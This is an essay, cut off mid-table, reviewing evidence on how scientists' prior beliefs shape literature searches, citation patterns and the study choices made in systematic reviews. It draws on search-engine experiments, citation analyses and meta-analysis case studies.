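In *How do scientists select articles in the PubMed database* (2012), Macedo-Rouet, Rouet and colleagues asked 16 neuroscientists and 16 researchers from other life sciences to carry out five searches on neuroscience topics in PubMed, a free database of medical and biological papers. The participants described their thinking aloud as they worked, then named one or two papers as their answer.

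All of the researchers found adequate papers in the time allowed, mostly with very simple searches. They differed much more in how they used the results, both in deciding whether to start reading or change the query and in choosing among adequate papers. Macedo-Rouet and colleagues suggest that researchers may have different ideas of how PubMed works, or different cognitive abilities and styles.

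Prior belief could be another reason, but this experiment could not detect it. Participants did not choose the topics, and half of them worked outside neuroscience and may have had few opinions about them. The experiment does show that trained researchers rely heavily on their own judgment when they pick papers from a list, so belief could influence their choices.

In *A plea for minimally biased naturalistic philosophy*, Polonioli (2017) argues that prior beliefs probably influence literature searches, because people often favour their existing beliefs when they look for information elsewhere. A researcher reviewing the benefits of believing in free will, for example, might overlook results she would rather not find. Polonioli also quotes the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who warned that writing a good review often involves "an aggressive search for evidence that fits the hypothesized pattern."

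This is a reasonable argument for expecting some bias, but we can't use it to estimate how much. Hart and colleagues found that people's preference for material they agreed with varied widely, and reversed when they needed to know the other side's case. A scientist who expects hostile referees may have the same need.

Experts in other fields can search one-sidedly without realising it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, tracked the eye movements of expert chess players as they tried to solve a problem. Once players had a first idea, their attention went to information that fitted it, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives. This suggests expertise and good intentions may not be enough to make a search even-handed, though searching a chessboard is very different from searching a database.

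### From a belief to a query

A belief could distort a search in two steps. First, a researcher who expects exercise to relieve depression types "exercise benefits depression." Then the search engine ranks papers partly by how well they match those words, so papers about benefits appear near the top. She reads the first few and finds what she expected. If she had typed a neutral query, or if the engine had returned the same papers whatever the wording, her belief would not have affected the results.

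In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) tested both steps in 21 studies with 9,906 people, none of them recruited as scientists. In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote the query they would use to learn more about each. A query is directional if it presumes one answer, as "coffee health risks" does. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of every query, for instance from "more related to health risks" to "more related to health benefits."

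In the next six studies, new participants searched Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad," and then gave their opinion. The researchers assigned the phrases at random, so the two groups should have started with similar beliefs on average.

| Topic | Share of queries that were directional | Correlation between belief and query | Gap in belief after opposite searches (d) |
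|---|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Impact of nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Economic impact of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Impact of bitcoin on society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

People tended to word their queries in line with their beliefs, but only slightly. Belief accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the direction of queries where the correlation is 0.13, and about 6% where it is 0.24. Most people wrote a neutral query on every topic.

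The link between belief and query was stronger when people searched for something they wanted to know. Leung and Urminsky asked another 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% said they had worded the query to confirm what they believed, and leaving them out lowered the correlation to just 0.31. Some of the others may have done the same and not wanted to admit it, but they had little reason to defend a view on something they had chosen because they were unsure.

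A belief and a query can also have the same cause. Someone whose heart races after coffee may think coffee is unhealthy and also have a good reason to look up its risks. But if the search engine returns mostly papers on risks, she will still get a one-sided picture.

### From a query to a changed opinion

The wording of people's searches affected their beliefs a good deal, with gaps of about 0.3 to 1.4 standard deviations after opposite searches. To check whether the search phrases alone had influenced people, Leung and Urminsky showed 251 others the same page of results, telling some that it was for caffeine's benefits, some that it was for its risks and some that it was for both. The three groups' beliefs did not differ, so the different results must have caused the gap in the main study.

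The assigned phrases were blunter than most people's own queries, but the results still mattered when people wrote their own. In one study, 674 people each named a food or drink and typed a query into a search engine that the researchers had built. The engine ignored their wording and returned Google's top ten results for either the health benefits or the health risks of whatever they had named. Afterwards, those who had seen the results on benefits rated its health effects at 4.30 on average, and those who had seen the results on risks rated them at 3.62. (The paper gives the standardised size of this gap as 1.97, but its own test statistic implies about 0.35.)

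Chatbots had a similar effect. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries. The answers acknowledged the other side. The one about caffeine's benefits, for example, also warned of insomnia and a fast heartbeat. The two groups' beliefs still differed in the direction of the queries on all four topics, by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. ChatGPT was then running GPT-3.5, and the size of the effect may be different with today's far more capable chatbots.

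These experiments tested each step separately. Another study followed 751 people through the whole process, from their initial belief about caffeine to the query they wrote and then to their belief after searching. Half searched Google with their own query, and the rest had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks." Each extra point of initial belief was associated with a belief after searching that was 0.64 points higher among people who used their own query and 0.55 points higher among those who used the broad query.

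The wording of a query helped prior beliefs persist, but it explained only a small part of their persistence. Leung and Urminsky estimate that 0.045 of the effect passed through the direction of the query. If two people started four points apart on the seven-point scale, they would be about 2.6 points apart after searching with their own queries, and the wording would account for roughly 0.2 points of that gap.

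Much of the remaining gap may be reasonable, because under Bayes' rule, people who start with different beliefs should usually still differ after reading the same evidence. The study shows that a biased query can limit what people learn, but it does not suggest that better queries would bring most of them to agreement.

The effect could be larger or smaller for scientists. A specialist who already knows the main papers on both sides is less likely to be misled by one slanted search. But a specialist can also build an expectation into a query in ways an outsider would not notice, for example by using a name for a phenomenon that only one school of thought uses.

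### Why broader results helped more than warnings

People who search narrowly without noticing might correct themselves after seeing more results or thinking about the problem. Leung and Urminsky tested both. They asked half of 130 people to run a second search on caffeine, but this did not weaken the link between participants' initial and final beliefs. The correlation was 0.73 after two searches and 0.58 after one, which was not a significant difference in a group this small.

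They then had 431 people search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Some first had to consider how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. The gap between the benefits group and the risks group was 1.67 points without this prompt and 0.87 points with it, or about half as large.

Imagining the opposite result had worked better for Lord and colleagues' students in 1984, perhaps because they had the study in front of them. People who have searched only for caffeine's benefits can remind themselves that it also has risks, but they have to guess what the articles they missed contain.

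A search engine can supply the missing articles. In four experiments, Leung and Urminsky compared the usual results with broader ones, without telling participants about the change. In one, the broader version of a search engine alternated between results for the person's own query and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits." In another, a chatbot answered the person's question about age and mental ability either as relevantly as possible or with several points of view. The broader versions changed people's average beliefs in all four experiments, and participants found them just as useful and relevant as the usual ones.

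Broader results probably work better than prompts because they give people the information they are missing, but no experiment compared the two methods directly. In the four experiments, broader results made average belief after the search more positive. This shows that people responded to the extra information, but not that people who had disagreed moved closer together. The evidence on that comes from the study of the whole process, where the broad query weakened the influence of initial beliefs only modestly.

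Leung and Urminsky expect the benefit to be smaller when people hold strong views that they resist changing. This may apply to scientists who have defended a theory for years. A better search engine would show them contrary papers, but they might still judge those papers harshly.

### What academic search engines return

Google may respond to wording in ways that a search engine for scientific papers doesn't. *Examining bias perpetuation in academic search engines* (Kacperski, Bielig and colleagues, 2024) tested Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, two free search engines for academic papers. The study used a pair of opposite queries for each of three health topics and three technology topics, such as "coffee consumption health benefits" and "coffee consumption health risks." Automated browsers in Germany and the United States ran the 12 queries four times a day for eight days in September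 2022 and saved the top ten results.

The researchers then read the abstracts and scored each one 1 if it confirmed only benefits, −1 if it confirmed only risks, and 0 if it confirmed both or neither. The table gives the average score for the benefits query minus the average for the risks query. A figure of 0.60 would mean, for example, that six in ten results from the benefits query were one point more favourable. A negative figure means the risks query returned the more favourable papers.

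| Topic | Google Scholar | Semantic Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Vaccines | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Covid vaccines | 0.15 | −0.33 |
| Internet use | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Social media use | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Cryptocurrency use | 0.71 | 0.87 |

In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the results leaned the same way as the query. Kacperski and colleagues report an overall effect of 0.195, but this seems to be the figure for health topics on Google Scholar, where the three differences average 0.19. The simple average of all 12 differences is about 0.35.

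Semantic Scholar's results depended less on the wording than Google Scholar's did on the health topics, but more on the technology topics. Across all six topics, the two engines have almost the same average, at 0.35 for Semantic Scholar and 0.36 for Google Scholar. Kacperski and colleagues' conclusion that Semantic Scholar's results depended less on the wording is therefore true only of the health topics.

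Searches about coffee on Google Scholar returned results that leaned against the query, and the effect was stronger for covid vaccines on Semantic Scholar. Kacperski and colleagues suggest that the engines were matching the word "risks" regardless of what a paper reported about them. A paper reporting that coffee drinkers have a lower risk of diabetes would match a search for risks, even though it describes a benefit. Medical researchers often describe benefits as reduced risks, which may be why the health results were so uneven. On topics like these, a slanted query may not return results with the slant the researcher intended.

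The researchers also expected the wording to matter more on polarizing topics, but found no clear pattern. On Semantic Scholar, for instance, the wording made a large difference for internet use, which people consider fairly uncontroversial, and almost none for vaccines.

### How far the audit can be trusted

Every difference in the table is statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the 27,677 search results analyzed were the same few papers appearing repeatedly. The researchers rated only 242 different abstracts. Repeating a query for eight days shows that the engine's results are stable, but not that another query on a similar topic would give similar results. Small differences such as 0.07 and 0.11 could come from a single paper. The large, consistent differences on the technology topics are more convincing.

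Kacperski and colleagues included no neutral query because they found it hard to say what one would be, so their audit can't show which query in a pair gave the more distorted picture. If most good research on a topic finds benefits, for example, results that mostly report benefits are accurate, and results from a search for risks are misleading. An engine isn't at fault for returning papers about risks to someone who asks for them, but those papers can mislead her if she takes them as a fair sample of the research.

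The audit also covered only the first ten results. Someone who reads 200 abstracts will probably see many of the same papers whichever query she uses, and systematic reviewers usually have to search several databases by stated rules. The audit is a better guide to the quick searches scientists do when they want a reference for a sentence or a first impression of a topic. Kacperski and colleagues did not test subscription databases such as Scopus and Web of Science.

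Search engines might also learn a researcher's preferences and adjust her results to suit them. Ćurković and Košec (2018), in *Bubble effect*, warn that general search engines such as Google could trap researchers in a "(re)search bubble" in this way. Kacperski and colleagues found no significant differences between countries or browsers. But their automated browsers lacked the search history a scientist builds up over years, so the audit provides little evidence about this kind of personalisation.

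### Proposals for better search engines

Search engines could warn users when a query is slanted, as Kacperski and colleagues suggest. An engine can also rewrite the query without telling the user. Leung and Urminsky noticed that an AI version of Microsoft's search engine Bing changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons." But it did not do this consistently, and slanted queries about caffeine still affected people's beliefs.

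Paul von Hippel and Stuart Buck focus more on how search engines rank papers. Von Hippel describes their proposals in the blog post *Refuted papers continue to be cited more than their failed replications*. Since 1873, American lawyers have had indexes that show whether later courts have upheld, criticised or overruled a case. But academic search engines rely mainly on keywords and citation counts, so a famous study can stay near the top of the results after other researchers have failed to reproduce it. Von Hippel and Buck want transparent, responsive, open-source engines that help scientists assess how rigorous and reliable a study is.

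A warning on a study that failed to replicate would help a researcher who favours that study, because she would see the warning whenever she looked the study up. It would help less with directional queries, because it would not bring up the papers that her query missed.

Such labels are also hard to produce automatically. The service scite.ai sorts citations by whether they support or contradict the cited paper, but von Hippel and Buck found that it misclassified the example they checked. A reader of the blog had published a critique of another paper, and scite.ai recorded the critique as only mentioning that paper. It missed the critical passages because the critique used an abbreviation for the paper after first citing it.

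The blogger who published von Hippel's account points out that lawyers also have a stronger incentive to check. If a lawyer relies on an overruled case, the opposing lawyer or the judge may well notice. A scientist can build a career on studies that fail to replicate without facing similar scrutiny.

A Cambridge study, described in the University of Cambridge's *Don't sort by relevance*, recommends that academics generally turn off sorting by relevance, partly because it may favour papers that are already highly cited. Turning it off might make less famous work easier to find, but it probably wouldn't correct a slanted query, because the words in the query still help determine which papers are listed.

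### Scientists and ministers

The search experiments that measured people's beliefs did not test scientists, but a much older experiment tested whether scientists look for evidence against their own guesses. In *Psychology of the scientist*, Mahoney and DeMonbreun (1977) compared 30 scientists who had doctorates with 15 conservative Protestant ministers. Participants formed and tested hypotheses, as in Wason's 2, 4, 6 task, and the researchers recorded how often they chose tests that would confirm a hypothesis instead of ones that might disprove it.

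The scientists did not reason significantly better than the ministers. The ministers waited longer before suggesting an answer and ran more tests for each hypothesis. In the paper on referees, Mahoney made the stronger claim that the ministers used disconfirming logic almost twice as often as the scientists.

With only 15 ministers, the experiment can't show that they were better at the task or that the two groups were equally good. But if scientific training gave people a large, general advantage at testing their own ideas, it would probably have shown even in groups of this size. Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt's *When Falsification Fails* describes another study, from 1983, in which nearly half of 72 scientists failed to recognise the basic logical rule that a theory is false if it implies a result that does not occur.

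The experiment suggests that scientists, like other people, tend to look first for what they expect to find. It is not evidence that scientists protect their beliefs, because a participant in a number puzzle has held the hypothesis for only a minute or two and loses nothing by giving it up.

### When it makes sense to look for what one expects

Klayman and Ha (1987) argue in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that looking for what one expects is often a sound strategy. They call it the positive test strategy and argue that researchers were wrong to equate it with confirmation bias. Someone who tests a case that should fit their hypothesis may still find that it doesn't.

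Whether this can happen depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. Suppose someone working on the 2, 4, 6 task guesses that the numbers must increase by two. The table shows which tests could prove her wrong under three possible rules.

| Actual rule | Can a triplet that fits her guess disprove it? | Can a triplet that breaks her guess disprove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 fits the rule |
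| Any three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 breaks the rule | Yes: 4, 6, 2 fits the rule |
| Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 breaks the rule | No |

Wason chose the rule in the top row, where the positive test strategy always fails. If he had chosen the rule in the bottom row, only that strategy would have worked.

Klayman and Ha give the example of an astrophysicist with a hypothesis about which stars have planets. Suppose that 100 stars out of 1,000 have a rare kind of planet, and that her hypothesis picks out 100 stars, of which only 60 have one. If she checks a star that should have the planet, there is a 40% chance that she will find her hypothesis wrong. If she checks one of the 900 stars that should not have it, the chance is only about 4%, because just 40 of them do. When the thing she is looking for is rare, a positive test, which checks where she expects to find it, can be the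 quickest way to discover a mistake.

Telling people to try to disprove their ideas can make them worse at a task. Garavan and colleagues asked 20 science students to work out the laws of motion in a simulated universe. Those who were told to think of several hypotheses and try to disprove them did significantly worse than the others. The researchers suggest that people find it very hard to try to disprove something they believe, especially in a complicated situation. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that scientists would search better if they tried harder to find contrary evidence.

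The defence of positive tests is weaker for a literature search. The astrophysicist doesn't control what her telescope shows her, so she won't see a planet that isn't there. But a researcher who types "exercise benefits depression" helps choose her results, because the search engine looks for papers that match her words. She may still find trials that showed no benefit, especially since reports of such trials often mention the benefit being tested. If the engine favours papers that report benefits, though, she can't treat the shortage of contrary papers as a fair test of her belief.

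A variation on Wason's task suggests a practical solution. Garavan and colleagues describe an experiment by Tweney and others in which participants looked for two rules at once, one for triplets of increasing numbers, called DAX, and one for all other triplets, called MED. Sixty percent of participants got the DAX rule right at their first attempt. They tried to disprove their guesses less often than people in the earlier experiments, but they learned the boundary between the two rules by looking for examples of each in turn.

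A researcher could do the same by searching for "exercise benefits depression" and then for "exercise no effect depression," and reading an equal number of results from each. She would search first for what she would expect to find if exercise helps depression, and then for what she would expect if it does not. Leung and Urminsky found that asking participants to do a second search did not help, but the participants worded it themselves and did not have to look for the opposite answer.

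## What citation records show

Anyone can read a scientist's reference list, but we rarely know what she searched for or which papers she skipped. Even decades later, researchers can compare the studies she cited with those she could have cited. Unlike the search experiments, citation records show what working scientists did in real papers on questions they cared about.

### How to measure selective citation

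A researcher lists the studies available on a question at a given date and sorts them by conclusion. She then sorts the papers that cite them by the position they take, and checks whether each side mostly cites studies that agree with it.

In 1987, Peter Gøtzsche used an early version of this method on trials of anti-inflammatory drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, as he recounts in *Citation bias* (2021). For each of 76 trial reports, he looked up earlier trials of the same two drugs, counting only those published more than two years before the report so that its authors had had time to find them. The cited trials were more favourable to the new drug than the full set in 44 reports, less favourable in 22, and representative in 10. If authors had chosen trials without regard to results, about as many selections should have been favourable as unfavourable. But they may have been serving a manufacturer's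 interests rather than defending a belief, since Gøtzsche also found many biases in favour of sponsors' drugs.

Citation patterns can also reflect the age of the studies. A 1995 study found that reviews of pneumococcal vaccines were twice as likely to cite unsupportive trials as supportive ones. All seven trials in adults from before 1980 supported the vaccines, while six of the seven later ones did not, so the reviewers may have preferred recent work.

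Researchers also need to find the available studies without relying on other papers' reference lists. Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019) point out in *Selective citation in scientific literature* that these lists lead to cited papers and miss those no one has cited.

Authors leave out most of what they could cite, so a missing study is not in itself a sign of bias. Gøtzsche describes a review of 1,523 trial reports whose authors had cited fewer than a quarter of the relevant earlier trials. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) defines citation bias as a systematic error in one direction, so omissions count as bias only if they favour one side.

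### Four trials of diet after a heart attack

In 1961 the American Heart Association advised people who had had heart attacks to eat less saturated fat and slightly more polyunsaturated fat, though no randomised trial had yet tested this in such patients. Four appeared between 1965 and 1968. Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, studied how reviews used these trials up to December 1984, when a conference at the US National Institutes of Health endorsed a similar diet. No other trial that met Leng's criteria appeared before then, so reviewers had the same four to draw on throughout.

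Only the Oslo trial, published in 1966, supported the diet. Patients on it had fewer repeat heart attacks and less angina, but sudden deaths and total deaths did not differ significantly. The other three trials, of soya-bean oil, corn oil and a low-fat diet, found no clear benefit, and their papers presented the results as evidence against the treatment.

Leng found 62 reviews that cited at least one of the trials and discussed their results for heart disease and death. Leng classified a review as supportive if it implied that the trial evidence favoured the diet, unsupportive if it implied that the evidence did not, and neutral if it described the results as conflicting without taking a side. The table shows how many reviews of each kind cited each trial.

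| Position of review | Reviews | Oslo (supportive) | Soya-bean oil | Corn oil | Low-fat | Cited only Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 28 | 28 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 23 |
| Neutral | 17 | 17 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Unsupportive | 17 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

Of the 28 supportive reviews, 23 cited only the Oslo trial. They didn't mention the contrary trials, even to criticize them. Among the unsupportive reviews, nine cited trials on both sides, five cited only trials that agreed with them, and three cited only the Oslo trial but still concluded against the diet. Neutral reviews were the most thorough, and six of them cited all four trials.

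Four trials in major journals are unlikely to have overwhelmed reviewers. The unsupportive reviews were more balanced, but that doesn't prove that the people who wrote them were more fair-minded. Three of the four trials supported their view, so they could cite all four and still make their case, while a supportive reviewer who cited all four would have had to explain away most of the evidence.

### Why a preference for significant results is not enough

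The Oslo trial was also the only one with statistically significant results. Positive-outcome bias could therefore explain why 57 of the 62 reviews cited it, whether or not they supported the diet. But it doesn't explain why supportive reviews cited the other trials much less often than neutral and unsupportive reviews did. The soya-bean trial, for example, appears in 88% of the neutral reviews, 71% of the unsupportive ones and 18% of the supportive ones. If all reviewers had shared the same preference for significant results, these figures should have been similar.

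We would expect this pattern if reviewers who believed in the diet left out the trials that contradicted it. But Leng knew only what the reviewers wrote about the trials, not what they had believed beforehand. If a hurried reviewer with no prior opinion read only the best-known trial, he would probably conclude that the diet worked. Leng would then count his review as supportive, even though his belief came from what he read.

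Leng raises this problem but does not resolve it. The advice of 1961 is some reason to think belief often came first, since many doctors had probably accepted the diet before there were any trials to cite. Each explanation could also be true of some people. If committed reviewers left out three of the trials, later reviewers who relied on their work could have formed an honest opinion from the Oslo trial alone.

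### The salt controversy

Researchers also disagree about whether whole populations would be healthier if they ate less salt. *Why do we think we know what we know?* (Trinquart, Johns and Galea, 2016) examined 269 reports on the question published from 1978 to 2014. About two-thirds were comments, letters or narrative reviews. The study classified 146 reports as supporting the claim that eating less salt prevents heart disease, strokes or early deaths, 88 as contradicting it and 35 as inconclusive. The reports cited one another 2,156 times.

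The odds that one report cited another were 1.51 times as high when the two reached the same conclusion, after adjustment for their dates, the type of report cited and the standing of the journals. For example, agreement would raise a 15% chance of citation to about 21%. This preference is moderate and much weaker than the one in the supportive diet reviews. Whether the cited report contained new data mattered far more. The odds of citation were nearly ten times as high for a primary study as for a comment, letter or narrative review.

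The figure of 1.51 may overstate the influence of belief, because scientists often cite their own earlier papers, which usually agree with them. Trinquart and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the pattern. But they also counted every citation without checking whether it was supportive or critical, so a paper that cites an opponent only to criticise her counts as citing the other side. The figure may therefore understate how much authors favoured their own side's evidence.

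Neal (2016), in *The salt wars described but not explained*, objects that the pattern is hard to interpret because Trinquart and colleagues didn't assess the studies' quality. Neal chairs the Australian division of World Action on Salt and Health and argues for eating less salt. If one side has better studies, both sides should cite them more, which could explain why that side's work gets more citations overall. It wouldn't explain why each side prefers its own work, unless they disagree about which studies are good. They may well disagree, since scientists tend to rate a study more highly when they agree with its result.

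Trinquart and colleagues also found that about five in six co-authorships were between scientists on the same side. This is partly automatic, because they classified scientists by the conclusions of their reports, and co-authors of a report share its conclusion.

### A claim about muscle disease

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces one claim through the medical literature. Many researchers believe that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce β amyloid, and that this protein, known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, damages them. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim, linked by 675 citations.

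Four papers had experimental data that supported the claim, and six had data that refuted or weakened it. The ten papers received 214 citations, 94% of which went to the four supportive ones, or about 50 citations per supportive paper and two per critical paper.

The quality of the papers does not seem to justify this. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and none reported how many muscle fibres were affected. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands.

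Two of the other critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones. One reported that immune cells invading the muscle produced the protein, and that this also happened in other inflammatory muscle diseases. The researchers must have known about their own data, but they never cited them again, while citing other experimental papers on β amyloid 104 times.

This doesn't prove that they were protecting a belief. Greenberg notes that scientists often have little more to say about a negative result, and that a strong hypothesis helps them win grants. Nine funded grant proposals on the subject cited experimental data 23 times, and 20 of those citations were to the supportive papers. Only one of the other three acknowledged evidence against the claim.

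The other two presented a critical paper as support. In one such paper, the researchers found no β amyloid in three of five patients and very little in the remaining two, yet three later articles cited the paper as confirmation. A simple count would treat these as citations of contrary evidence, so anyone studying citations has to read what the authors wrote about each source.

Many other authors may never have heard of the critical papers, because no review article mentioned them. Of the citation chains that Greenberg traced, 95% passed through at least one of four reviews by the same research group. Greenberg suggests that the claim spread as an information cascade, in which people accept the prevailing view because others have. Authors who trusted those reviews would leave out the critical papers without having any preference themselves. A few biased researchers could therefore produce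 a very one-sided literature even if most of its authors were fair.

### How common selective citation is

Case studies are a poor guide to how often this happens, because researchers tend to pick striking cases. Leng, for example, chose a field in which critics had already alleged selective citation. *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) brought together 52 studies from many fields. On average, articles with statistically significant results were cited 1.6 times as often as other articles, and articles whose authors concluded that their hypothesis was supported were cited 2.7 times as often. The evidence was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences. Of the 52 studies, 29 found citation bias, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none.

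Part of the citation advantage for significant results may come from the journals. One of the studies looked at 458 articles. Those with significant results received twice as many citations, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the journals' impact factors, which measure how often their articles are cited. Gøtzsche objects that a significant result may help an article get into a prestigious journal, which then brings it more citations, so the adjustment can hide a real disadvantage for null results. That is a good objection if we want to know whether null results are neglected, but a scientist who mainly cites prestigious journals is not necessarily favouring positive results herself. Search engines that rank highly cited papers first may add to an article's existing lead.

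These ratios don't show whether scientists cite what they already believe, because they leave out the citing author's position. Urlings and colleagues considered it in a study of 169 papers on whether bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, harms human health. They found 808 citations out of 12,432 possible ones between the papers. The odds of a citation were about 1.5 times as high for studies with significant results, close to the earlier average. But papers were hardly more likely to cite a study whose outcome matched their own (odds ratio 1.06, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.42).

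This is the best evidence against a general tendency to cite in agreement. A moderate preference is still possible, but the interval barely overlaps with the one from the salt study (1.38 to 1.65). The difference may be real, because the two fields are not equally divided. Only 28 of the papers on bisphenol A concluded that it was harmless, compared with 92 that found harm, so there may have been no strong opposing camp. Other factors also affected citation much more than a study's results did. The odds of a citation were about five times as high when the two papers shared an author, and about three times as high for papers by the most cited authors in the field. Gøtzsche describes the same team's 2021 study of six research areas, which again linked citations to positive results, the authors' authority and the journal.

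### Never found, rejected or forgotten

A reference list does not show why an author left out a contrary study. She may never have found it, may have read it and thought it unsound, or may have forgotten it.

The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the damage done by emitting a little more carbon dioxide. In *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, Tol (2024) tried to identify which earlier estimates economists probably knew about. If an economist had not cited an estimate but had cited a paper that did, Tol assumed that she knew of it. This is only a rough guide, because Leng mentions research suggesting that authors have read just a fifth of the papers they cite, so they may well not have studied those papers' reference lists.

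Tol's results suggest that scientists sometimes have a reason to leave out evidence they agree with. Economists who published high estimates tended to leave out earlier high ones, perhaps to make their own look more original. The evidence is fairly weak, since some of the relevant tests fell short of the usual threshold for significance. Tol also has a side in the debate, having published estimates that are lower than most.

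Believers who know about a contrary trial may either ignore it or attack it. In a commentary on the salt study, Ioannidis (2016) gives examples of both. Supporters of beta-carotene kept citing the original claim and ignored the randomised trials that refuted it. Those who believed that vitamin E prevents heart disease found many faults with the trials. They were just as unwilling to accept the results, but their reference lists might look balanced because they cited the trials they criticised.

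A scientist with good reason to distrust a study should still mention it in a review, because readers may have different prior beliefs and can't weigh evidence they don't know about.

In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop describes how she forgot to cite a conflicting study. In talks on children's language disorders, she usually cited three twin studies that had found a strong genetic influence. When one twin had a disorder, the other was much more likely to have it too if the twins were identical. But in a twin study published in 2005, the other twin often did not have the disorder, whether or not the pair were identical. Bishop had worked with the three researchers who published it and knew their findings well. She realised only when checking the literature for a review that she had left the study out of her talks for a year or two. Her explanation is that she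 had formed a clear view and had difficulty remembering results that didn't fit it.

Unlike a reference list, this testimony shows that Bishop had found the study. It also suggests that she didn't reject it, since she worked out a plausible reason for its different results only later. The story is mildly embarrassing, which makes it easier to believe, although it also supports her lecture's argument.

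Bishop's account is weaker evidence about why she left the study out, because people can report that something didn't come to mind but have to guess at the reason. She may have been reusing a talk she had written before 2005, in which case she might also have left out a new study that agreed with her. One case also can't show how common such lapses are, and few scientists who forget a contrary study will notice.

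Bishop admits that she would almost certainly not have described Greenberg's study if it had found no citation bias, and says it is impossible to know how much of the selective reporting in literature reviews is deliberate. She suggests testing how well people remember studies for and against their position when they summarise a literature. Researchers could at least distinguish forgetting a study from never having found it if they first recorded scientists' opinions and then gave each scientist equal numbers of studies on both sides.

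## How studies are chosen for systematic reviews

Many of the reviewers who supported the heart diet left out the trials that contradicted them, and no stated rule required them to explain why. Researchers developed systematic reviews partly to prevent this. Andrew Oxman, who helped develop them, surveyed medical journal editors in the mid-1980s about how they judged review articles. Guyatt and Oxman (2009) recall in *Medicine's methodological debt to the social sciences* that most editors relied on picking an expert to write the review. Only one required authors to use scientific methods and describe them, and that editor's journal published very few reviews as a result.

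Stated rules make a review easier to check, but someone still has to write them and apply them. The researcher reviewing exercise and depression would face choices like these:

| Decision | An example of the choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Exercise alone, or exercise with coaching and follow-up? |
| Search | Which databases, languages and search terms? |
| Eligibility criteria | Only patients with a diagnosis, or anyone with low mood? |
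| Screening | Does a trial of gentle yoga count as exercise? |
| Outcomes | Symptoms when the programme ends, or a year later? |
| Pooling | Which trials are similar enough to combine, and how much should small ones count? |

A reviewer could defend either answer to most questions about which trials to include, and her readers can't tell whether she would have chosen differently if the trials had come out the other way. People who run a trial can write their plan before any results exist, but a reviewer usually knows how the main trials turned out before she writes her eligibility criteria. She may therefore settle on a rule that keeps the trials she trusts, perhaps without noticing.

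Reviews of the same question often disagree. *When and how to replicate systematic reviews* (Karunananthan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparison of 40 pairs of reviews matched on treatment and outcome, in which over a third of the pairs had discrepant results. Reviewers' prior beliefs are one possible reason, but reviewers also make mistakes and search at different times.

### One set of trials, two results

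How reviewers pool trials can change the answer even when they agree on which trials to include. For example, twenty trials tested whether a magnesium infusion saves lives after a heart attack. The largest, with about 50,000 of the 63,000 patients, found no benefit, while the smaller trials on the whole suggested a large one.

A fixed-effect model assumes that the trials all measure the same true effect, so the biggest trial dominates the result. For magnesium, this model gave an odds ratio of 1.02, or no benefit. A random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between trials, which gives small trials more influence. It gave an odds ratio of 0.65, or about a one-third reduction in the odds of death. Reviewers can justify either model, and someone who has seen the trials can guess which result each will produce.

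In *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Shrier, Boivin and colleagues (2008) gave eight experienced reviewers the results from both models and details of the trials, and told them to ignore anything else they knew. Five agreed that magnesium had been shown to help and three disagreed. Four of the eight would have recommended it. The reviewers had disagreed even after the first ten trials, when the two models gave almost the same answer. But Shrier and colleagues did not record what the reviewers believed beforehand, so the split may reflect their training or caution about side effects.

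### Two groups review screening for depression

Goodyear-Smith, van Driel and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of decisions made in meta-analyses of depression screening*, examined the decisions behind conflicting reviews of whether doctors should routinely give patients a questionnaire to detect depression. Gilbody and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2001, 2005 and 2008 and never favoured screening. Reviewers for the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on preventive care, favoured it in 2002 and 2009. American guidelines recommended screening, and British ones recommended against it.

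The five reviews of depression screening drew on 26 randomised trials. Each review examined whether screening improved the detection of depression, its treatment and patients' health. Across the five reviews and three outcomes, no two of the 15 sets of trials were the same. For one outcome, Gilbody's 2001 review pooled four trials and the Task Force's 2002 review pooled seven others. Both groups could have used all 11, except possibly one recent trial.

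The overlap was greater than this example suggests. Goodyear-Smith and colleagues write that no trial was in all five reviews, but their table lists five trials that were. Their statement is true only of pooled trials, and the 2009 review pooled none.

They then looked closely at the Task Force's 2002 review and Gilbody's 2005 review for Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care. The reviews included 19 trials between them, and Goodyear-Smith and colleagues had rated how far each trial favoured screening, with ++ as the most favourable rating.

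| Included by | Trials | Rated ++ | Rated + | Rated − | No rating |
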